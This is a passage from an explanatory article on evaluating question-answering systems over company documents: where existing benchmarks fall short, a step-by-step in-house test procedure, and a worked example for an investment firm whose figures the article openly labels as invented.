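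None of these suites tests access permissions. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll files shouldn't get an answer drawn from them, so the right answer to a question can depend on who asks it. Suresh and colleagues say that their agent preserves the access controls of the company's existing search system, but their three benchmarks contain no restricted documents, so the scores don't test that claim.

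Miola and colleagues list ConvFinQA, a set of conversations about company reports in which later questions build on earlier ones, but according to Choi and colleagues, search isn't one of its core tasks. T²-RAGBench uses standalone versions of ConvFinQA's questions to test search. This removes the difficulty of a follow-up like "And the year before?", which gives a retriever nothing to search for if it receives only those words.

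Benchmark scores also don't reflect how much harm a confident wrong answer can do. Even the "correct minus wrong" measure subtracts only one right answer for each wrong one. For an analyst who puts a wrong figure into a published forecast, one error may outweigh fifty correct lookups, while someone who checks the page anyway loses only a minute. The right penalty depends on the user, so the company has to set it.

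The field evidence is mostly about the questions people ask, as in FinDER, with much less about what happens after they get an answer. Suresh and colleagues say that trial deployments shaped their design, but the results they report come from public benchmarks.

### Running a test in-house

A company can fill many of these gaps with a few hundred of its own questions.

1. Draw questions at random from search logs, emails and chat messages, and keep the original wording, abbreviations included. Questions that staff invent for the test will be tidier than real ones.
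2. Have someone who knows the documents write each answer, with its unit and an allowed margin, and mark every passage it needs. A second person should do a sample independently, since disagreements show which questions are ambiguous.
3. Keep the unanswerable questions in the proportion in which they occur. Add a few follow-ups, a few questions about documents that have changed, and a few from users without access to the answer.
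4. Set aside about a third of the questions for adjusting prompts and search settings, and don't touch the rest until the end.
5. Run RAG, full text and an agent with the same language model over the whole collection. If the collection doesn't fit the context window, the full-text system must first search for the right document.
6. Count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and record cost and waiting time.
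7. Trace the failures by rerunning them with the marked evidence, and compare a few tables with the original PDFs to catch parsing errors.

The number of questions needed depends on how small a difference matters. If exactly one of two systems answers correctly on a fifth of the questions, about 120 questions give a margin of error of ±8 points on the difference in their accuracy, and about 300 give ±5.

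Suppose an investment firm follows 60 industrial companies, including Calder and Orrin, and has 900 of their filings. It collects 300 questions from its analysts, tunes its systems on 100 and tests them on the other 200, of which 40 have no answer in the filings. The results below are invented, except for the costs, which are calculated from the prices and NVIDIA's token count above. The last row combines existing results, using the agent's response wherever RAG declined to answer.

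| Design | Right (of 160) | Wrong (of 160) | Declined (of 160) | Answered although unanswerable (of 40) | Cost of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, 10 chunks | 104 | 24 | 32 | 6 | $2 |
| Search for the filing, then full text | 122 | 22 | 16 | 12 | $33 |
| Agent | 134 | 14 | 12 | 8 | $220 |
| RAG, then the agent if RAG declines | 126 | 28 | 6 | 11 | $75 |

The agent's lead over full text is 12 questions, or 7.5 points. If the agent alone was right on 20 questions and full text alone on 8, the margin of error is ±6.4 points. The agent is then probably better, though perhaps by very little.

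Combining RAG with an agent gives 22 more right answers than RAG alone, at a third of the agent's cost. But it also gives 39 wrong answers, more than any other design (full text gives 34 and the agent alone 22), because it keeps every mistake RAG made with confidence and adds some of the agent's.

Per thousand questions, the agent therefore costs $187 more than full text and gives 60 fewer wrong answers, or about $3 for each error avoided. A few minutes of an analyst's time spent finding and correcting a wrong figure costs the firm more than $3, so the firm chooses the agent, provided its analysts will wait up to two minutes for an answer.

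RAG failed on 56 answerable questions. In 40 of them, the search missed part of the evidence, often because it returned the right table from the wrong year. The firm next tries a cheaper improvement based on these failures. It adds the company and fiscal year to every chunk and reruns RAG on the 100 tuning questions. If this halves the number of wrong answers, the firm will collect new questions and compare RAG with the agent again.
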